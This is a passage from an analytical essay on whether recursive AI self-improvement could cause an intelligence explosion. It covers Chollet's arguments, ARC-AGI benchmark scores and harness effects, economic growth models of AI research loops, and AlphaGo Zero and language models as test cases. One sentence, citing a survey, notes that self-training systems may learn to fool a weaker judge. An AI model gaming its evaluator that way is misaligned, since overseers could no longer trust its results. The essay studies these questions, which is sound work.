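The first version remained a serious obstacle for about five years. In June 2024, when he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for solving it, Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that he doubted a language model would reach 80 per cent within a year. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent using a great deal of computing. In a January 2025 post, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet replied that people did not appreciate how simple the test was. He said he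 had designed it as the most basic test of the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, so a system that failed it lacked that ability almost entirely, but a pass was little indication of how close a system was to human intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation's page on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lists a score of 97.5 per cent on the first version in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025, kept the grids but required test-takers to combine several ideas in one puzzle. Early scores, now out of date, were very low. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5 got nothing right and that o3 scored only 1 to 2 per cent. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24.03 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2025).

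ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with simple turn-based games without instructions. A player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The score depends on how few actions the player takes, so it directly measures experience in Chollet's sense. To get a human baseline, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

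At the launch, Chollet presented the games as exposing how badly AI models deal with novelty, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*. The best model at the time scored about 0.5 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's figures. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It also preserves the model's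 hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

ARC Prize tested both models at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The costs are for a whole run, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
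|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gap is just as wide when the settings match. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at full effort. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain at that setting probably came from keeping a better record of the game. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it finished about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and used about half as much text.

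OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9 per cent as the model's own score. On these figures, the score belongs to the model and a memory system together, and one might compare the adapter to Otto's notebook. It would be equally misleading to treat 62.7 per cent as the score of the bare model. A person who forgot everything after every move, apart from a few notes, would also play badly, and we would not call the result that person's true ability. The model cannot run without some harness, so every score is for the model and its harness together.

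The model also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness, and replacing it with Astra in the same harness raised the score eightfold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes leaving Sol unchanged while preserving its reasoning and condensing its conversations. If tripling applied to the 7.8 per cent, Sol would reach about 23 per cent, far below Astra's score with the Standard harness. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI used its own set-up, but it goes against the 2017 claim that a better brain in the same surroundings gains little. In these games, improving either the model or the harness helped a lot, and improving the model helped more.

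Astra also did well on the measure Chollet cares about. With the adapter at the maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure even after machines could finish the games. Astra compares less well on energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

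The denominator of Chollet's formula includes both priors and experience, but the action counts measure only experience in the game. Astra came to the games with knowledge from far more text, code and puzzles than any person has seen. In 2019 Chollet warned against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, raises a related worry based on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. Companies that want a high ARC score have an incentive to train their models on similar games.

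ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker intended. ARC Prize considers Astra a "step-function change" in capability but doesn't claim that it is general intelligence. The games are small, their rules never vary, and each has a fixed goal, unlike most problems in the world. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended invention.

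### A taller tower or a rounder ball

In spring 2026 Chollet gave a new reason to doubt that intelligence could grow without limit. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Towell's blog post of 10 April, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that increasing it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. He thinks human intelligence is already close to the bound, and that people can use tools to get most of the advantages machines have in speed and memory.

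Coin flips illustrate such a bound. Suppose each coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the task is to guess the next flip. Laplace's rule is then the best possible method. On average, it guesses right 67 per cent of the time after one flip and 73 per cent after ten. Someone who knew every coin's exact bias would be right only 75 per cent of the time. A learner that already matches Laplace's rule cannot improve by becoming more intelligent, because the ten flips contain no more information about the coin. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post, makes the same point against people who imagine a superintelligence drawing vast conclusions from almost no data.

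So there is probably a limit to how efficiently a machine can learn, at least for a given range of problems and given starting knowledge. This rules out unlimited growth in one kind of intelligence explosion. If a machine improved itself only by learning more from each piece of evidence, its gains would have to shrink as it approached the limit.

But the argument sets no limit on a machine's speed, its memory, the number of its copies or what the copies achieve together. A machine no better than Laplace's rule at predicting one coin's tosses could predict those of a billion coins at once. Tools do not give people the same advantages, because a person can store a library on a laptop but still has to read it at human speed. In 2018 the fastest competitor at memorising a shuffled pack of cards took 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits per second, while an ordinary internet connection carries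 millions of bits per second.

Towell adds that a notebook doesn't increase the number of things a person can consider together. Someone can write down 500 variables but think about only a handful at a time, and so may miss a pattern that involves all 500. His example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among all their parts. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, so by Chollet's definition it may not be an especially intelligent learner. It still does what no biologist can do unaided, which shows how far achievement can rise without more efficient learning.

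No one has shown that people are near the bound, either. Towell largely accepts that they are, though only on the kinds of problem that human brains evolved to handle, and cites a human score of about 85 per cent on ARC. But Chollet built ARC from ideas that come naturally to people, and a high score on it doesn't show how much better an ideal learner would do. The ideal can't be calculated in general, and even its definition depends on which problems one expects to meet. The little evidence available suggests that people are not near the bound. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra needed about half as many actions as the median person, so unless its prior knowledge explains the whole difference, ordinary human performance there is some way from the optimum.

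### Why one line is not enough

Chollet compares intelligence to a ball that can improve in only one direction, towards perfect roundness. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to any single measure of this sort. Building on work by Susan Schneider, they define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information. They say it varies along very many dimensions, because there are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to decide how much each should count.

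Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any formula for combining scores on different abilities will have a rival that is about as plausible and ranks the systems differently. Suppose that one program scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, and another scores 60 and 80. If the subjects count equally, the second program has the higher average, 70 to 65. If mathematics counts double, the first program leads by about 73 to 67. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count learning ability and acquired skill as two of the many dimensions of intelligence, so on their view even Chollet's ratio covers only part of it.

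They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. A program may recognise thousands of kinds of object, yet mislabel a picture after a change too small for anyone to see. They don't think such mistakes prove that the program understands nothing, just as optical illusions don't prove that about us. By the same reasoning, Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of its abilities elsewhere, and earlier models' near-zero scores were weak evidence that they lacked intelligence in general.

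Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument challenges the graph that people usually draw of the intelligence explosion. If intelligences cannot be placed on a single line, then intelligence cannot be the quantity that grows exponentially. This is the measurement objection again, and it weakens the graph more than the feedback loop. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think it unlikely that a machine will surpass people at nearly everything, as Good's machine had to, and expect AI to keep some weaknesses for as long as its design differs from ours. Those weaknesses threaten the loop only if one of them is in an ability that AI research requires.

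### What Chollet now thinks about self-improvement

Chollet has since founded a laboratory, Ndea, to build a different kind of AI. The current method relies on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet said that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". According to The Decoder, Ndea's system would assemble programs from a library of reusable parts. Each time it solved a problem, it could add the new ideas it had found to the library, making it better at solving the next one.

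That is self-improvement, and Chollet apparently now sees it as a goal. He discussed his plans in March 2026 on Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. According to a machine-written summary by Summify, he said that artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as 2030, that its core might be under 10,000 lines of code working with a large store of knowledge, and that his laboratory's approach prioritizes recursive self-improvement. The summary is poor evidence of his exact words, but the last point agrees with The Decoder's account.

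None of this commits Chollet to predicting an intelligence explosion. He had already accepted in 2019 that recursive self-improvement is real, and improvements to Ndea's library could slow to a halt, as the AI's did in his 2012 model, if the most useful ideas were added first. His reason for expecting a limit has changed. In 2017 he argued that the body and surroundings would hold back any brain that improved alone, whereas in 2026 he expects a limit because a learner can extract only so much from its evidence.

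Chollet's newer argument is closer to Good's view than his older one, because it treats intelligence as something that a system has and that engineers can improve, up to a point. It also relies more on the bottleneck objection. Even if learning efficiency has a ceiling, a self-improving machine can still gain from faster chips, more copies and a larger store of knowledge, so Chollet would need to show that the supply of chips, experiments and data cannot grow fast enough to sustain an explosion.

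## The bottleneck objection turned into growth equations

Chollet never estimated how much a shortage of chips, experiments or data would slow a self-improving machine. In 2017, the year of his essay, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied economists' existing formulas for such questions to AI, in a paper that Cunningham and colleagues treat as the foundation of the economics of recursive self-improvement. The three economists described both production and research as a large set of tasks that machines take over one at a time. If every task is essential, growth comes to depend on the tasks that are hardest to improve, however good machines become at the rest.

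### What a bottleneck costs

Suppose that AI research has two inputs, thinking (T) and experiments (E), which both start at 1 and carry equal weight. A standard formula for research output, R, is

R = (½·T^ρ + ½·E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one helps little without more of the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. If σ is 1, the formula becomes √(TE). The table gives research output when thinking increases and experiments stay the same.

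| Thinking multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| No limit | 2 | no limit | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking only doubles output, as in the earlier example of a system that takes three months to design and three months to train. If σ is 2, a millionfold increase in thinking multiplies output about 250,000 times, and a shortage of experiments hardly matters.

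So the bottleneck objection needs more than the claim that thinking and experiments are complements. If σ were 0.9, they would still be complements, but the ceiling would be 512 times the original output. Chollet's argument works only if σ is well below 1 or if most of the weight is on experiments.

Yudkowsky's guess that speeding up researchers' brains 1,000-fold might bring 50-fold progress implies, with equal weights, a σ of about 1.08, which makes thinking and experiments very slight substitutes. But in the MIRI reply he also guessed that if the computers became 1,000 times faster and the researchers did not, progress would speed up fivefold at most. If we take five as the figure, both guesses fit a formula in which thinking has about two-thirds of the weight and σ is about 0.88. Yudkowsky's numbers therefore make thinking and experiments complements, as Chollet would expect. They also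 put the ceiling at about 4,000 times the present rate of progress, which is too high to reassure anyone worried about an explosion.

### An attempt to measure it

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how four AI laboratories responded to changes in the prices of researchers and computing power. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money should use about σ per cent more computing per researcher. A large response suggests that the two are substitutes, and a small one suggests that they are complements.

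Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. When the calculation counted all the computing power available for research, computing power looked like a substitute for researchers. When it assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, computing power and researchers looked like complements.

The same data can support both results. Suppose, as an invented example, that the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was while wages stay the same, and that a laboratory responds by using 30 times as much computing per researcher. This gives a σ of about 1.5. But if a useful experiment also needs 30 times as much computing, because the models are larger, then each researcher runs the same number of experiments as before, although the price of an experiment has tripled, and σ is 0. Which calculation is right depends on whether small experiments show how a large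 model will behave, and researchers can't tell that from the spending figures alone.

Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest a direct test in which a laboratory randomly assigns teams different amounts of labour and computing. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Managers would probably struggle to answer precisely enough. In the first row of the table, doubling the thinking raises output by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2, and few managers could judge their own productivity that closely. The difference becomes obvious only after thinking has increased by much more than any laboratory has yet experienced.

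### The growth equation for AI research

The first formula gives research output at one moment. To find out whether progress speeds up, one also needs to know how today's research affects tomorrow's. Most recent models start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for the growth of technology. As Ord presents it,

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means the efficiency of the software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power.
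- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast.
- β, which is above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by 29 per cent.

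With a fixed number of human researchers, A grows more slowly than an exponential, because the exponent 1 − β is less than 1. Now suppose that AI does all the research. The supply of labour then depends on the amount of computing power, C, and on how efficiently the software uses it, so L = C·A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this has the same form as the growth equation in the first section, dA/dt = k·A^r, with

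r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is exponential when r equals 1. Whether r is above or below 1 depends on how much research effort is duplicated and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Solomonoff's model included neither effect, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1 and β to 0.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3 and each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

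| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20.2 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Years to 20 doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) | 100.9 | 20 | 5.2 |
| Years to infinity | never | never | 5.3 |

A modest difference in r separates a forecast of a century from one of about five years, so a forecast from this equation depends on accurate measurements of λ and β. Their ratio is enough to tell whether growth accelerates, which it does if λ/β is above 1. Under steady growth this ratio, often called the return to research, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For computer chips, the figures Bloom and colleagues collected give a ratio of about 5 (35 per cent a year divided by 7 per cent).

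Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known application of this reasoning to AI software in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and asked whether better software could then drive progress without more chips. Based on past improvements in software, they concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome the growing difficulty of research. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of full automation, which removes human labour as a bottleneck before the calculation begins.

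### How strong is the loop now?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself. They call progress self-sustaining if it would go on accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

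Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Their product measures the effect of one trip round the loop, in which better software makes a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the extra effort improves the software. If a 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further improvement of more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates.

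They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one number. One point on the index corresponds to about 15 per cent more training compute, or an equivalent improvement in software. They assume that both software efficiency and research effort have been tripling each year, so the return to research is 1. A one-point gain therefore produces another one-point gain only if it raises research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research 15 per cent more productive to meet this condition.

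Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model that Anthropic released in early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2 to 4 per cent per point.

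So the loop appears too weak to sustain itself, but it could still speed up software progress. At 9 per cent per point, a 1 per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.56 per cent, which leads to another 0.32 per cent, and so on. If this continued, software would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as it would from outside inputs alone. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

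The conclusion is also sensitive to the assumption that software efficiency grows threefold a year. One estimate listed in the paper is tenfold, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 per cent, below the paper's figure of 9 per cent. Another is 2.5-fold, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent. The assumed growth in research effort may also be wrong. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort has grown faster than the paper assumes, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

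### Spurts, and acceleration in only some abilities

A loop that passes the test today may fail it later. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each part uses half the computation. If AI makes one part a thousand times more efficient, the total computation falls by only about half, and improving that part further saves almost nothing. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other part. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

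The acceleration could also be limited to the narrow capabilities useful for AI research, if better software improved broad capabilities less and less. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found a similar pattern. Self-training works where a program can verify the answers, and it deteriorates where it relies on a weaker judge, which the system may learn to fool.

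Outside inputs can also grow. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, and these help produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops add to the core loop, so if the core loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops need to contribute only another 0.44. Nobody has yet estimated their strength, and they are slower because factories and power stations take time to build. But this version of the model is the closest to Chollet's own picture of a mind and its environment developing together, and in the model that joint development can produce an explosion.

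### Better researchers or more of them

Ord points out that many of these models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than intelligence. In the equation L = C·A, the number of AI researchers grows because each one needs less compute to run, but they never become more intelligent. This avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, since machines could also work on becoming more intelligent if that helped more.

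But the lower bound depends on whether many ordinary researchers can replace a brilliant one, which Tadepalli (2026) thinks is implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students would be enough, multiplying copies of a mediocre program may not produce an explosion.

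Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, and people do the tasks that AI cannot.

An intelligence explosion needs fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability, because neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, research output soon reaches a ceiling. When AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited computing power can raise output only to about six times what the human staff would achieve alone. The ceiling is about 370 times at 90 per cent of tasks and about 134,000 times at 99 per cent. Improving capability alone is not enough either, because the same computers have to cover more tasks. If they supply only as much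 labour as the human staff, automating every task can at most double output.

He then estimates a return for each, with a threshold of 1 as before:

| | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli ran simulations that varied all his inputs to reflect their uncertainty, and 49 per cent produced an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grew fastest. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ by a factor of ten.

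This is consistent with the finding that the loop is currently too weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength at today's level of automation, while Tadepalli asks what eventually happens if present trends in automation continue. The loop could be below the threshold now and rise above it once AI does most of the work.

The 49 per cent figure needs two large qualifications. First, Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. He states that his model does not cover shortages of computing for training or experiments, so it leaves out the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Second, his estimate of capability relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if an AI succeeds at it in half of its attempts. Ord warns that this resembles an engineer's measure of the average time between failures. It could become infinite if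 a system were perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it lacked creativity or learned slowly. An AI's success at long tasks is some evidence about which research tasks it can take over, but the hardest research tasks may be of a different kind.

### How long each round takes

All the equations so far contain a simplification that favours an explosion. They treat every improvement as if it fed back at once, when in practice someone has to design, train and test the next system first. Ord's theorem deals with these rounds one at a time. It states that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

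1. The generation times, which are the lengths of successive rounds, have a finite sum.
2. The gains from successive rounds add up without limit.

The first condition is much harder to meet. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting it. If they take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, though it takes 12,367 rounds to fill ten years. If they take 1 year, 1/4 of a year, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into about 1.64 years.

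The size of the gains matters little. With the second series, capability would become infinite after 1.64 years even if the rounds added only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. It would stay finite at every date with the first series, even if each round squared it.

Shrinking doubling times are also not a reliable sign of singular growth. If a laboratory released a system every six months, and successive releases multiplied capability by 2, 4 and then 16, the average doubling time would fall from six months to three and then to one and a half. If the pattern continued, growth would be far faster than exponential, but every system would still have finite capability.

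Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI can rewrite its harness in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. The fast kinds of improvement cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably run out unless the slow kinds also advanced. He finds it plausible that growth would be exponential while humans do the research, accelerate as automation shortens each generation, settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off.

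Such a limit would not make the process safe. If AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of change. The theorem is also of little use for predicting an explosion from current data, because both of its conditions concern the whole future of the process. A laboratory could measure a loop strength above 1 this year and still not know how far its generation times would fall. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report their generation times.

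Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit from a different model. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and uses it to measure how much further improvement each improvement generates, after allowing for research getting harder. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. But if the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can at most double every six months, however much research the laboratory does in between. More spending speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress does not prove that the loop sustains itself.

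Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose that each unit of improvement at one of two similar laboratories leads to 0.6 further units there and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Their joint acceleration resembles the industry-wide one that Hanson expected.

### Data as the slow input

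Data could set a minimum generation time even if computing were plentiful. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disagree about this. Davidson expects AI systems to learn mostly from material they generate themselves. For example, they can write many mathematics problems and train on the solutions that prove correct. He also expects AI to find a much more efficient way of learning, since humans show that one is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed far more practice.

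Reed replies that much of the knowledge needed for AI research does not exist in a form a machine could learn from. Some of it is in the habits of experienced staff, and some depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, he expects the recording would take months. The first attempt would probably fail, and people would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. He thinks delays like these could extend the process by several years.

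In the first formula's terms, Davidson and Reed disagree about whether efficient learning can substitute for experience of the world. Davidson's argument is strongest for skills that resemble ones the machine can practise on a computer. The teenager's 20 hours of learning to drive are weaker evidence than they seem, because they follow some sixteen years of seeing, moving and watching other people drive. Reed's argument is strongest for knowledge that nobody has yet, because even an efficient learner has to wait for the experiments. Money can pay for more experiments at once, but this helps less when each one depends on the last.

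### What the letter A leaves out

These models answer one of Chollet's complaints, that intelligence is treated as if it achieves results by itself. Their equations also include chips, human labour, experiments and data. Anyone who believes that experiments are the bottleneck can choose a low σ and calculate the consequences. The models are therefore a good way to express the dependence claim, that thinking needs suitable surroundings.

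The isolated-brain view can return, however, through the meaning of A. When A is a single number attached to a program, the equation implies that the program's efficiency is the same whatever it runs on. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence against this from the computer scientist Hans Gundlach and his colleagues, who found that many improvements in AI software help large models much more than small ones. As an extreme illustration, they suppose that capability is

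C = min(A, T) · T

where C now stands for capability and T for training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 then adds nothing until someone supplies more computing. In such a world, a program that improved only its own code would soon come to a halt, much as Chollet argued in 2017. The real relationship is probably less extreme. Developers may also have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build large models, and might have found others if computing had been scarce.

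Burtsev avoids part of the problem by modelling a whole research system, including people, computers and testing procedures. He says that his measure of capability is not a universal scale of intelligence. This approach fits the constitution claim, but it also means that a program rewriting its own code improves only one part of the system.

The way researchers measure A creates a further difficulty. They usually estimate software progress as the improvement that remains after accounting for training compute, so anything else that made AI better counts as better software. Some of that improvement may have come from better data, which people collected, wrote or checked. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of it did. Suppose half of the measured growth in efficiency came from data that only people could supply. If they stopped supplying it, the return to research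 would fall from 1 to 0.5, and each new point on the capabilities index would have to raise research effort by about 31 per cent instead of 15. If AI could produce equally good data itself, the threshold would not change.

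## AI systems as test cases, from AlphaGo Zero to research agents

Working AI systems provide some direct evidence of how far a program can improve before it needs something from outside, which the growth equations cannot settle. One can ask what each system achieved without a body and what its surroundings supplied. The answers differ a good deal among a program that plays a board game, one that learned from human writing, and one that does AI research.

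### Go from nothing but the rules

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had started by learning from records of games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, saw no human games at all. David Silver and colleagues described how it learned in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). For any position, a neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The program trains this network in a loop:

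1. Before each move, it searches through about 1,600 possible continuations, using the network to choose which moves to explore and to judge the positions they lead to.
2. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays one of these and records which moves the search preferred.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
4. The program adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
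5. The better network makes the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky pointed out that even the most talented person, reinventing Go alone, could not beat a professional. Human masters rely on centuries of recorded games and earlier masters' teaching. AlphaGo Zero overtook human players without this kind of external intelligence, which Chollet thought every individual mind needed. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general program could not overtake human skill at reasoning or science in the same way. He added that civilisation also taught itself, since it had no aliens to learn from.

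The usual reply is that the rules of Go are a perfect simulator that takes almost no computation to run. They determine exactly which position follows each move and who has won. If each of the 4.9 million games had been a day-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would have needed more than 13 years. A person playing ten games a day would need about 1,340 years to play that many. By Chollet's 2019 definition, then, AlphaGo Zero was an inefficient learner with an enormous supply of easily generated experience.

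DeepMind partly answered this reply in 2019 with MuZero, which planned its moves using a model of the game that it had learned. It played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi at least as well as its predecessor, which had planned with the actual rules. But MuZero learned its model from millions of games in which a perfect simulator still enforced the rules and determined the results.

Yudkowsky's comparison with civilisation therefore works better for some subjects than for others. Mathematicians can check a proof without running experiments, so mathematics is a lot like Go. People learned farming and medicine by trying things and waiting for crops to grow or patients to respond.

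Self-play also trains a program only on situations that its own play produces. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2023 with KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by playing itself. They trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, mostly by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo failed to defend. An amateur player, Kellin Pelrine, then learned the method and beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15.

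AlphaGo Zero is also a small example of feedback, since each network helped to train a better one. Its rating rose steeply for about a day and then began to level off. The program could not change the size of its network, its learning method or its hardware, all of which people had fixed. Yudkowsky did not count it as a seed AI, but he used it as evidence that a machine's ability can rise very fast. It is good evidence for that, at least where a simulator is available.

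### Language without a body

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies of AI research in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), and the fourth was that intelligence is all in the brain. As one example, she cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who predicted that machines would probably need about as many connections as a brain to understand documents as people do, and that better hardware would provide them. Mitchell pointed to research suggesting that people understand even abstract ideas partly through bodily experience. English speakers, for instance, describe affection as warmth. She also argued that human intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires and common sense, and doubted that anyone could separate out pure rationality and make it superhuman.

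Language models have since become much more capable, still without bodies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. In another test, models try to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. They succeeded in about a fifth of cases in 2024 and in nearly all fifteen months later. If Mitchell's charge means that a machine needs a body to do intellectual work at a human level, it now looks wrong for programming at least. It holds up better for work that needs hands, since Anthropic itself describes capable robots as still to come.

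But language models learned from very rich surroundings. Researchers estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a hundred thousand times as much language. A language model can explain why badly prepared nardoo is dangerous because people ate it and others wrote down what happened.

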